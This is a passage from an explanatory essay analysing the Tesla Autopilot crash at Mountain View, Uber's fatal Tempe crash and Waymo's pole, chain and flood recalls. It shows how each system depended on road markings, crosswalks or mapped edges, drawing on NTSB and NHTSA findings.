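That line separated Huang's lane from the gore, so missing it could steer a car toward the gore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lane is 3.6 metres wide, the gore to its left is 2 metres wide, and the network misses the worn line between them. If it takes the gore's far line for the left edge of the lane, the midpoint of the detected lane shifts 1 metre to the left. Where the gore has widened to 4 metres, the shift is 2 metres, which puts the midpoint just inside the gore. Once the car is there, the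 nearest line on each side is one of the gore's.

The log fits this account fairly well, since it ends with the car centred between the gore's two borders, but it does not prove the account. Autosteer began to turn left about a second before the reported loss of the lines, so either the times are approximate or something else started the turn.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The agency also says Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive. It attributes the severity of his injuries to the damaged attenuator, which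 it says had not been repaired because the highway patrol failed to report the damage and the state transport department had systemic repair delays.

Tesla also used a stand-in for the driver's attention, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A driver can supply this force while looking at a phone, and hands resting lightly on the wheel may not produce it. The NTSB had called it a poor surrogate for engagement before the Mountain View crash. Autopilot was on for the last 19 minutes of Huang's drive and detected no force for about a third of that time. It gave two visual alerts and one audible one.

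The steering error still matters even though Huang was distracted. Ars Technica's *Why emergency braking systems sometimes hit parked cars and lane dividers* (2018) points out that when a driver looks away, a conventional car will usually drift slowly out of its lane rather than turn sharply into the next one, and experienced drivers know how to catch that drift. But Huang knew the car had swerved at this exit before, which gave him good reason to watch the road.

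### A space between two lines

In effect, the car treated the gore as a lane. The paint was worn but still correctly marked the edges of the gore, which drivers are supposed to know is closed to traffic. Autosteer could find lines and stay between them, but it did not recognise that these two enclosed an area to keep out of.

Nothing else in the car checked that the space was clear. 4brad's *NTSB comes down hard on Tesla, Driver Monitoring, AEB*, a commentary by the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton, reports the agency's finding that Tesla had not designed the system to detect such a barrier. If the barrier had been removed and the lines left alone, the car would probably have driven into the gore the same way, which means that *a*(1, 1) and *a*(0, 1) were probably the same in the notation of the intervention test. Nobody ran the other comparison, which was to repaint the worn line and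 send the same car past it on a similar morning.

The closest thing to that experiment is an IIHS test on hills, where a crest hides the lines beyond it. The institute drove five cars over three hills, usually six times per hill. A Tesla Model 3 stayed in its lane in all but one of its trials, and a Mercedes E-Class did so in 15 of 18. A Volvo S90 stayed in its lane in 9 of 16 trials. An older Tesla Model S, with earlier software, did so in 5 of 18, swerving left and right as it searched for the lane. A BMW 5-series failed all 14 of its valid trials. A crest hides the road surface as well as the paint, so the test does not isolate the effect of losing the lines. But the wide spread in results shows that a car could lose sight of them without swerving.

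### Why the barrier did not count as an obstacle

Engineers had the radar-based cruise control of the time ignore stationary objects, including concrete barriers, and left them to the driver. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching, and subtracting the car's own speed gives the object's speed over the ground. That speed is zero for a barrier, but also for a tree, a bridge or an overhead sign. The radar measured an object's direction only crudely, so it could not separate the few stationary objects on the road from the many beside or above it.

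The system thus used stillness as a proxy for being out of the way. This usually works on a freeway, where nearly everything that stands still is off the road. In this case, the engineers had chosen the shortcut deliberately and knew when it would fail.

Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told Ars Technica that automatic emergency braking systems would generally ignore a stationary car at closing speeds above about 50 mph. At 20 mph, a car can wait until an obstacle is close before it brakes, but at 70 mph it has to start braking from much further away, when it is harder to tell whether the obstacle is in its lane. An unnecessary stop at that speed could cause a rear-end collision. Many carmakers also bought cruise control and lane keeping from different suppliers, and the two systems did not necessarily share data.

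Two months before Huang's death, another Tesla had also failed to brake for a stationary object, on a road with intact lane lines. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes that crash, in Culver City, California. A Model S on Autopilot was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. With nothing moving ahead of it, the Tesla sped up from 21 to 31 mph and hit the truck. The warning sounded half a second before impact, and the brakes did not engage. Nobody was hurt. Tesla told investigators that this older model would brake only if its radar and camera data matched, and that unusual shapes could delay or prevent a match. Fresh lane paint would not have helped that driver, and at Mountain View it would have addressed only the steering, not the failure to brake.

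### What Tesla changed

Wagman lists three changes that Tesla made in 2018. An updated vision system was better at recognising faded lines and predicting the lane. Alerts came sooner if the driver's hands were off the wheel and the car detected no valid line, or an unusual one. The third change, which Tesla called "Drivable Space", used the cameras to judge how far the clear road extended. As the car neared the end of that space, it sounded a chime and braked fully.

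Only Drivable Space let the car respond to a barrier regardless of the lane paint. It warned at most 2.5 seconds ahead, about 80 metres at the speed of Huang's crash, and Tesla intended it mainly to alert drivers and make crashes less severe. The better line detection reduced the chance of an error like the one in Huang's crash but left the car just as dependent on lines. The updates also did not force Autosteer to switch off when it lost the lines. The NTSB could not determine whether the improved system would reliably detect worn or unusual markings.

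General Motors' Super Cruise instead compared the road with a stored map of 130,000 miles of highway, accurate to 5 centimetres, and worked only on those highways. Ars Technica judged that Super Cruise would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because the map would have shown that the gore was not a lane. Worn paint does not affect a stored map, but the map records only where lanes are, not what is standing in them, so even a car with a perfect map needs some way to detect obstacles.

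Tesla also used lane paint to decide where Autopilot could run. Engineers call the roads, weather and speeds approved for an automated system its *operational design domain*. Since 2017, the NTSB had urged Tesla to confine Autopilot to highways without cross traffic. Phatak testified that Tesla was already following that advice, because the system worked only on roads with lane lines. In 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, and the driver died. Asked about that crash, Phatak said he believed the road had painted lines. It probably did, but a road with lane lines can still have cross traffic. As Templeton notes, the restriction the NTSB wanted would not have saved Huang, because he was on the kind of highway Tesla had built the system for.

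### Painting roads for machines

Highway agencies can improve the lane markings that cars steer by. The national manual on signs and markings, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), now includes driving automation systems among the road users that markings can be meant for. Maryland DOT's *MUTCD Part 5 Automated Vehicles* (2024) summarises the advice for agencies that want to help these systems, which includes lines 6 inches (15 centimetres) wide, strong contrast with the pavement, and maintenance that considers both human and automated drivers. The version in Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2024) also calls for broken lines of uniform length and for chevrons in exit gores "to distinguish them from travel lanes". Wisconsin's transport department tells its staff to remove unneeded lines completely and warns that the scars left behind can also be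 a problem.

The chevrons are most relevant to Mountain View because they make a gore look different from a lane, but they help only a car whose network has learned what they mean. Wider lines would probably not have helped. The lines that Autosteer followed into the gore were already 8 inches wide, wider than the manual recommends for automated vehicles, and the problem was that they were clearer than the worn line beside them. Repainting only some of the faded lines at a junction could make such an error more likely.

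Agencies need not use these provisions, according to TxDOT's Texas edition of the manual. The guidance is still changing, though slowly. NCUTCD, the national committee that proposes revisions, wants to move a passage on dotted edge lines because readers might think it weakens a requirement elsewhere in the manual. *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* describes tests of how well driver-assistance cameras track different markings, aimed at reducing crashes in which cars run off the road.

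Better markings could also increase reliance on them. As more roads are repainted, a lane-centring system works well for more miles, and its driver has more reason to look away. Failures become rarer, but the remaining ones happen on neglected roads that testers and drivers seldom encounter.

Maintenance is a more practical difficulty. California's rules required workers to repair a broken crash attenuator within a week. The NTSB found that one repair at this barrier took more than two months in 2015 and another lasted from January to April 2017. An agency that did not repair this safety equipment on time is unlikely to keep every lane line clear enough for a camera to detect.

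Even so, the paint is worth improving. Clearer lines help human drivers, who also kept hitting this barrier, and cars already on the road whose makers may never update them. The objection is a good reason not to accept clear lines as a substitute for detecting obstacles. Carmakers can and should improve that detection without waiting for the highway agency to fix the paint.

### Lane keeping since then

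Some developers no longer write explicit rules such as "stay midway between the lines". *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a single network that takes in camera pixels and outputs the lane boundaries and the path the car should follow. But a network that learns from human driving can still come to depend on paint, as ALVINN did, and that dependence is harder to find because it is not written down. Tesla dropped radar from its newer models and relies on cameras.

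Investigations in 2026 have so far released little new information about faded or missing markings. In September, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation of openpilot after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In all five, the car hit a stopped vehicle, so the failure to respond to stationary objects may have outlasted the radar systems that first made it common.

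A crash in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man is closer to the Mountain View case. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla confirmed driver assistance was on but redacted its data. According to Electrek, 99.9% of Tesla's crash reports have such redactions. The redactions hide the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without those details, the public cannot tell whether a car followed the wrong line, lost track of the right one or had no line to follow.

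## Tempe, 2018: crosswalks as the place where pedestrians cross

Unlike the stationary barrier at Mountain View, a person crossing a road moves, so a car has to predict where she will be when it reaches her. On 18 March 2018, five days before Walter Huang's crash, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group got that prediction wrong in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., well away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. It was a modified Volvo XC90 that drove itself along routes Uber had mapped in advance, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

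### From a class to a path

At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres a second, so its software has to predict where an object will be several seconds later. Recent movement alone is a poor guide. For example, a car slowing down in a left-turn lane is still pointing straight ahead, so a prediction based only on its movement would have it continue straight through the junction. The software can predict better if it also assumes where the object is trying to go.

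NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber's software predicted where objects would go. When lidar, radar or cameras detected an object, the software assigned it a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then inferred a goal from the class, which for a vehicle in a travel lane was generally to continue along that lane. The software generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history. If one of those paths intersected the car's own, the car changed its speed or steering.

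The software assigned no goal to an object in the class "other". It treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as if it had just appeared.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres ahead. The NTSB's timeline gives the class and the predicted path from then on.

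| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
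| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept one classification long enough to build up a history, it used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

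The NTSB's measurements give a rough idea of what the discarded positions would have shown. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, about 6 metres from the curb judging by the lane widths. She had therefore covered about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 1.8 metres a second. At that pace she would have crossed the 4.1-metre lane, entered the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact, and been well inside it when the car arrived. The software first placed her partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. If it had extended a straight line through the two earlier positions, it would have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead.

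At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Stopping from 43 mph in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 0.85 *g*. Police found that the car could manage 0.92 *g* on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 *g*. If a hazard required harder braking, the software treated it as an emergency and delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, which was no longer possible.

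### What the crosswalk had to do with it

The nearest crosswalks were 116 metres to the north and about 820 metres to the south. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict such a person's path from their speed and direction, but only while it continually classed them as a pedestrian.

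By implication, the system could assign the goal of crossing the road only to a pedestrian near a crosswalk. It therefore used the crosswalk as a proxy for people about to cross. Engineers had designed this link, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that a network had learned it from data.

The crosswalk rule applied only to objects classed as pedestrians, and the software never classed Herzberg as one, so the rule probably does not explain why the car hit her. The NTSB's wording is confusing. In one sentence, the agency says that the software failed to class her as a pedestrian and mispredicted her path partly because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it describes classification as combining data from the sensors, without mentioning location, and says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. This fuller description is probably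 more accurate.

According to the agency's analysis, the software made the wrong prediction because it failed to identify her as a pedestrian, discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, and had no jaywalking goal to assign to her.

If Uber's map had shown a crosswalk where Herzberg crossed, the car would probably have hit her anyway. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it would still have had no reason to predict that she would cross. In the notation of the intervention test, *a*(1, 1) and *a*(1, 0) may well have been the same, and both wrong. Uber could have checked this by adding a crosswalk to the map and replaying the sensor data, but the NTSB mentions no such test.

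The lane probably contributed more to the car's error than the crosswalk did. Like crosswalks, lanes are a convention, and vehicles and bicycles usually travel along them. Engineers had also built that assumption into the software, so it predicted that Herzberg would travel along the lane.

Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them for such encounters. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs directing pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

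### The probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

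The agency also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to address their tendency to become complacent. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing well enough.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with those systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Even so, the simulation suggests that a fairly simple braking system could have responded to a person on a collision course without relying on assumptions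 about where people cross.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere along the road. It kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, no longer delayed emergency braking, and braked even if that would only soften the impact. Volvo's systems stayed on, and each car carried two operators.

Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The newer software classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. It would probably have prevented the crash, but the replay does not show which change mattered. Even the old rules might have predicted her path from her walking speed if the software had consistently classed her as a pedestrian.

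A car built to allow for people crossing anywhere may also brake for people who are only standing at the curb. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after its changes, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### Do networks learn the same link?

Many newer predictors learn from recordings of pedestrians instead of relying on engineers to list possible goals. If most people in the recordings cross at crosswalks, a network could learn the same link between crosswalks and crossing that Uber's engineers wrote down. There is little evidence on whether this happens. None of the studies described here removed a crosswalk from a scene while keeping the pedestrian's movements the same. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*, say a scarcity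 of public data severely hinders research on how pedestrians and vehicles interact on less structured roads.

Some designers still specify crossing places by hand. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) drew four zones on a junction in Aachen, Germany, one over the zebra crossing and three over places where people crossed informally. They gave a network each pedestrian's zone and the time until the pedestrian would collide with nearby vehicles if nobody changed course. The average error over the next 2.4 seconds fell only from 19.0 to 18.4 centimetres, but the number of predictions off by more than a metre on average fell by a third. They added both kinds of information at once and also changed the network's structure, so the zones' contribution is unclear. Including informal crossings avoids the gap in Uber's rule,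 but somebody has to draw the zones for every junction.

Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*. They filmed dense city traffic in India, where most of the pedestrians they recorded were away from signals and crosswalks. Two widely used datasets, JAAD and PIE, come from places where both are common. In the Indian data, four path predictors all did worse where there was neither a signal nor a crosswalk. The errors below are in squared pixels, for predictions of up to 1.5 seconds.

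| Predictor | Signal or crosswalk | Neither | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIETraj | 1,434 | 2,374 | 66% |
| MTN | 1,215 | 1,765 | 45% |
| SGNet | 281 | 329 | 17% |
| BiTraP | 296 | 341 | 15% |

SGNet and BiTraP use the position and size of a box around the pedestrian, not the image itself, so they cannot detect a crosswalk. Their errors must have grown for some other reason, most likely because people move less predictably on such streets. PIETraj and MTN rely heavily on visual features, and their errors grew much more. A learned dependence on crosswalks could explain this, but so could more cluttered streets. The scoring also differed, because SGNet and BiTraP were scored on the best of 20 predictions.

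Results on whether a pedestrian would cross at all suggest the opposite. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network PCPA scored 0.72 without signals or crosswalks and 0.66 with them. Another network, I3D, scored 0.64 without them and 0.48 with them. Networks that depended on crosswalks ought to have done worse without them. However, these networks were presumably trained on the Indian recordings, where a crosswalk would have been little help, so a network trained on PIE could still have learned to link crosswalks with crossing.

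In simulated tests for *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) recorded collisions on seven of ten jaywalking routes for one driving network and five of ten for another. They had no matching routes with a crosswalk.

An older study found a shortcut involving the car's speed in networks trained on PIE. Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, tested five networks that predict whether somebody will cross. In eight recordings, a person crossed between junctions, with no zebra crossing, while the car kept a constant speed. Each network got only two or three of the eight right. Eight cases are too few to show that the missing crosswalk caused the errors, and the car's constant speed could also explain them.

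In most of PIE's crossings, the recording car was stopped or moving slowly, often presumably because its human driver was already giving way. A model that received only the car's speed scored 0.83 on the same scale, higher than the published scores of three of the five full networks. In the 17 cases where somebody crossed while the car was accelerating, the five networks were right only 12% to 41% of the time. A self-driving car with a predictor that relies on speed might not expect a pedestrian to cross until it had already slowed for some other reason.

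## Phoenix, 2024: a utility pole with no curb in front of it

On 21 May 2024, a driverless car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in an alley. The car was empty and had been driving north along the alley on its way to pick up a passenger in downtown Phoenix. Unlike the moving person whose path Uber's software had to predict in Tempe, the pole was stationary.

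The crash happened at 11:47 a.m. in clear weather, according to Waymo's report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2024). The alley was within the system's operational design domain. Nobody was hurt, but the car needed towing. 12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash* quotes the waiting passenger, who heard the collision.

*Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that poles lined both sides of the alley at road level, with no curb in front of them. Yellow stripes along each side showed vehicles where to drive. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher 'Damage Score'* (DeMattia, 2024) places the poles within the yellow lines. By either account, the car probably crossed a painted line to reach the pole. Waymo's recall report does not mention the paint. Cars often must cross an edge line to pull over, so the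 software may not have treated the stripes as a boundary.

### What the map does and what the sensors do

Waymo maps an area before its cars carry passengers there. Employees first drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, and lidar builds a three-dimensional picture (Waymo, 2020). Engineers turn this into a map of lane lines, traffic signals, speed limits and other permanent features. The maps also record curbs and sidewalks, according to a Waymo safety report (Waymo, 2020). On the road, the car gets permanent features from the map, so it can use its sensors mainly to detect whatever moves or has changed.

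Some lines in the map are hard road edges, which the car must not cross. In a Waymo patent, Ng, Grue and colleagues describe map edges that define the area where a car may drive. Because the car stays inside these edges, its software does not need to identify what is beyond them. The map presumably has a hard edge along any curb.

The car depends on its sensors for objects on its side of the road edge. Waymo's perception software gives each object a *damage score*, presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do. Waymo has not published how it calculates the score, but an older patent application suggests why a car might need one. *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018) describes driverless cars often stopping abruptly or swerving for things they could have driven over, such as plastic bags.

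Ferguson and colleagues proposed a classifier that sorts unmapped objects into those a car can drive over and those it cannot. It would learn from other vehicles, counting an object as drivable if a vehicle drove over it and as not drivable if a vehicle slowed down or went around it. The classifier would also give a confidence value, which the car would compare with a threshold before deciding whether to keep to its path.

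### The four conditions

Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). The car could hit a pole, or a similar permanent object, if all of the following were true:

1. The pole was inside the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
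4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo presumably listed these together because changing any one of them would have prevented the collision. If so, the behaviour of a car heading for a pole comes down to a simple rule. Let *E* mean that the map has a hard edge in front of the pole, *S* that the pole's damage score is high, and *N* that the car has some neighbouring object to avoid. Then

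the car stays clear if *E* or *S* or *N*.

In the alley, the score was low and nothing else stood nearby, so the outcome depended entirely on *E*. With the mapped edge as the cue in the intervention test, *a*(1, 1) is "avoids" and *a*(1, 0) is "drives on". The car therefore relied on a convention, in this case a line in a database rather than a physical curb. Waymo has not published a test that confirms this. The evidence is the company's description of the defect, which is fairly strong because its engineers had the code and the car's recordings.

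Most poles on city streets stand behind a curb, so passing thousands of them safely doesn't show whether a car would avoid a pole if there were no curb.

The low damage score shows that the sensors had detected something, since the software cannot score an object it has not detected. It is less clear how many poles scored low. Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post, argues that a wrong setting marked every utility pole as safe to hit, and acknowledges that this is partly speculation. Waymo's wording is slight evidence against this, because there would have been little need to list the score as a separate condition if every pole had scored low. A Waymo spokeswoman also told TechCrunch that the cars had trouble with narrow, permanent objects "in certain situations". The software may have calculated the score from each object's apparent shape and got it wrong only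 for some poles.

Safe Autonomy points out that driving straight down the alley would probably have been uneventful, because the poles were at the sides. Pulling over moved the car towards them, so a test of ordinary driving through alleys could have missed the problem.

No other object stood beside the pole. If a parked car or a rubbish bin had been there, the robotaxi would have steered around it and missed the pole as well. Waymo's cars may therefore have avoided some low-scoring poles elsewhere only because of what happened to be next to them. This is an inference from the filing, and Waymo gives no figure for how often it happened. Though not a convention like a curb, a bin would also have kept the car away from a danger that the software had scored as minor.

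Safe Autonomy asks how the low score could have survived reviews, simulation and road testing. Some invented numbers suggest part of the answer. Suppose that the software gives every pole a low score, that one pole in 500 has no mapped edge in front of it, that a car's path runs into one in 1,000 of those, and that half of these have nothing else nearby. If these chances are independent, the car hits

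1/500 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/1,000,000

of the poles it passes. Road testers who only counted collisions would need about a million poles to expect one, even though the score was wrong every time. That does not excuse the simulations, in which an engineer can put a bare pole in front of the car in an afternoon.

### Built in or learned

Engineers designed the car to rely on hard edges, which it must not cross, and Waymo has its own specifications for where the map should include them. It is much harder to say why nothing else stopped the car. Waymo entered "NR" ("not reported") in the space for the cause of the defect. NHTSA headed its acknowledgement letter *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), where ADS means "automated driving system", but the letter does not identify the error.

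Somebody could have typed the damage score into a table, as Safe Autonomy guesses, or a trained network could have produced it. The patent application shows that Waymo had considered learning something similar by 2016, but not that it used the method in 2024. Ferguson and colleagues also suggested leaving out objects near bumper height, since a car would not drive over them anyway. That filter would have removed a utility pole before classification, so the 2024 score probably worked differently.

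If Waymo did train the score on other vehicles' behaviour, curbs could have affected it indirectly. Drivers rarely swerve around a pole behind a curb, because it is not in their way. Recordings of ordinary traffic would therefore contain few examples of drivers avoiding poles, and a network trained on them might not learn that poles are dangerous. There is no evidence that this happened at Waymo, but it is one way that a built-in rule and a learned one could fail in the same situation.

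Later descriptions of the software do not settle the question. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which Waymo published a year and a half after the crash, describes a large learned model that identifies objects, produces maps and proposes paths for the car. A separate layer of software then checks those paths.

### Two repairs

Waymo produced map updates between 21 May and 4 June, and installed new software in every affected car between 29 May and 3 June. By 6 June, all of those cars were also using the new map. The recall covered 672 vehicles, which ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* describes as the entire fleet. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 June, after completing the work.

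The map update put a hard road edge between such poles and the drivable surface, so the car would now behave as if the alley had a curb. The software update was meant to improve the car's response to the poles themselves. DeMattia describes this as a higher damage score for telephone poles, which is plausible, but Waymo's report does not include that detail.

The table gives the behaviour to expect from each repair on its own if it worked as intended. These are not test results.

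| Situation | Map edge only | Better response to poles only |
|---|---|---|
| The Phoenix alley | Avoids the pole | Avoids the pole |
| An alley where the map lacks the edge | May hit the pole | Avoids the pole |
| A pole put up after mapping | May hit the pole | Avoids the pole |
| A pole that the software still scores too low | Avoids the pole | May hit the pole |
| A pole removed since mapping | Keeps away from the empty space | Uses the space |

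Only the software repair would help in an unmapped alley, because it addresses the hazard itself. Waymo's robotaxis depend on having a map, so in practice this means an alley where the map is incomplete or out of date. The map repair works only at poles that Waymo has found, but it is a useful second defence because it does not depend on correctly assessing the pole from sensor data.

Safe Autonomy even argues that there was no mapping error, because the alley's whole surface was drivable except for the poles, and that the new edge is only a workaround. But Waymo wrote in its filing that the updates would ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the old map lacked an edge the company's own standard required. According to Wessling, a spokesperson also called the problem "a mapping and software issue". Still, the blog is right that the car's failure to avoid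 the pole is the more serious fault, because a map of a whole city will always have some omissions and a car should be able to avoid a pole despite them.

Waymo has not published results for the new software running on the old map. Those results would show how much the car still depends on the edge. In June 2026, one of its cars reversed into a pole in a Phoenix parking lot at 1 mph, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA (2026). The crash is weak evidence that the repair failed, because the report gives no cause and reversing into a parking space is a different manoeuvre from the one in the 2024 crash.

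### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars were hitting other stationary objects too. Eight days before the pole crash, the regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), after 22 reports that included 17 collisions, some of them with gates and chains. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA told Waymo that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

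That led to another recall a year later. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles and collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo had begun work on a fix before the investigation opened. It released the final software on 7 November 2024 and had it in every car by 26 December, more than four months before it filed the recall in May 2025. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation that July, citing both recalls.

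In both recalls, cars hit thin, stationary objects on ground they were otherwise free to use. But the second recall does not show the same reliance on a missing convention, because a chain across an entrance, like a concrete barrier, is both a convention and something a car can hit. In its letter, NHTSA counts chains and gates that control traffic as traffic control devices, so the cars that hit them had failed to respond to a marking that was there.

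In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its software detected the barriers or to how it responded to them, so it is unclear whether the cars missed the chains or detected them and kept going. Waymo again left the cause blank. The remedy was a software update, with no change to the map. In one of its 2026 recalls, which involved flooded lanes, Waymo explained more clearly whether the cars had failed to detect the hazard or had detected it and continued.

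The map could still have played a part. An owner may put up a chain only when a parking lot is closed, so a map made during the day could show an open entrance. If the software assumed the way was clear because the map showed an entrance, the car was relying on a convention. NHTSA evidently saw this kind of risk, because it asked Waymo how it dealt with traffic control devices that had moved since it mapped an area. Waymo did not mention the possibility in its recall report.

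After the software update, Waymo reported at least six more collisions with chains between April and September 2025, all at 8 mph or less. The first two were at parking lot entrances in Phoenix and Tempe, according to NHTSA's records, and the rest were in Tempe, Los Angeles and Austin. Three of the six happened between midnight and 3:15 a.m., which is consistent with chains being put up after closing time, but six cases are too few to establish this. Waymo says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions. The later collisions do not contradict this, because its fleet was driving far more, about two million miles a week by the autumn of 2025, according to NHTSA.

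## Floodwater and closed freeways: two Waymo recalls of 2026

The Phoenix robotaxi hit a pole that its software had scored as nearly harmless, and a line in the map would have kept it away. Two recalls that Waymo filed in 2026 are harder to explain by a missing marking. One involved a car that detected floodwater and drove into it, and the other involved cars that drove past signs and cones marking the danger.

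### Into Salado Creek

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the flood carried the car into Salado Creek, and that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

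Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. On higher-speed roads, its cars might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. The car in San Antonio had therefore detected the water.

Waymo mentions no barrier or closure sign at the water's edge. The road was a normal route with a lane in Waymo's map, so the conventional cues at the site probably all favoured driving on.

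Slowing down makes sense in a thin sheet of water, where the main danger is losing grip, but it does little good in water deep enough to float a car. The Waymo car may have had room to stop. From 40 mph, a gentle stop at 0.2 to 0.3 *g* takes about 54 to 82 metres. Waymo has not published the distance at which the car detected the flood, but it wrote that the car "proceeded at reduced speed", which sounds more like a planned response than a failed attempt to stop.

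### Why a car might enter water it has detected

Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its filing, as it did in its filings about the pole and the chains. At least three explanations are plausible, and the filing does not give enough information to choose among them.

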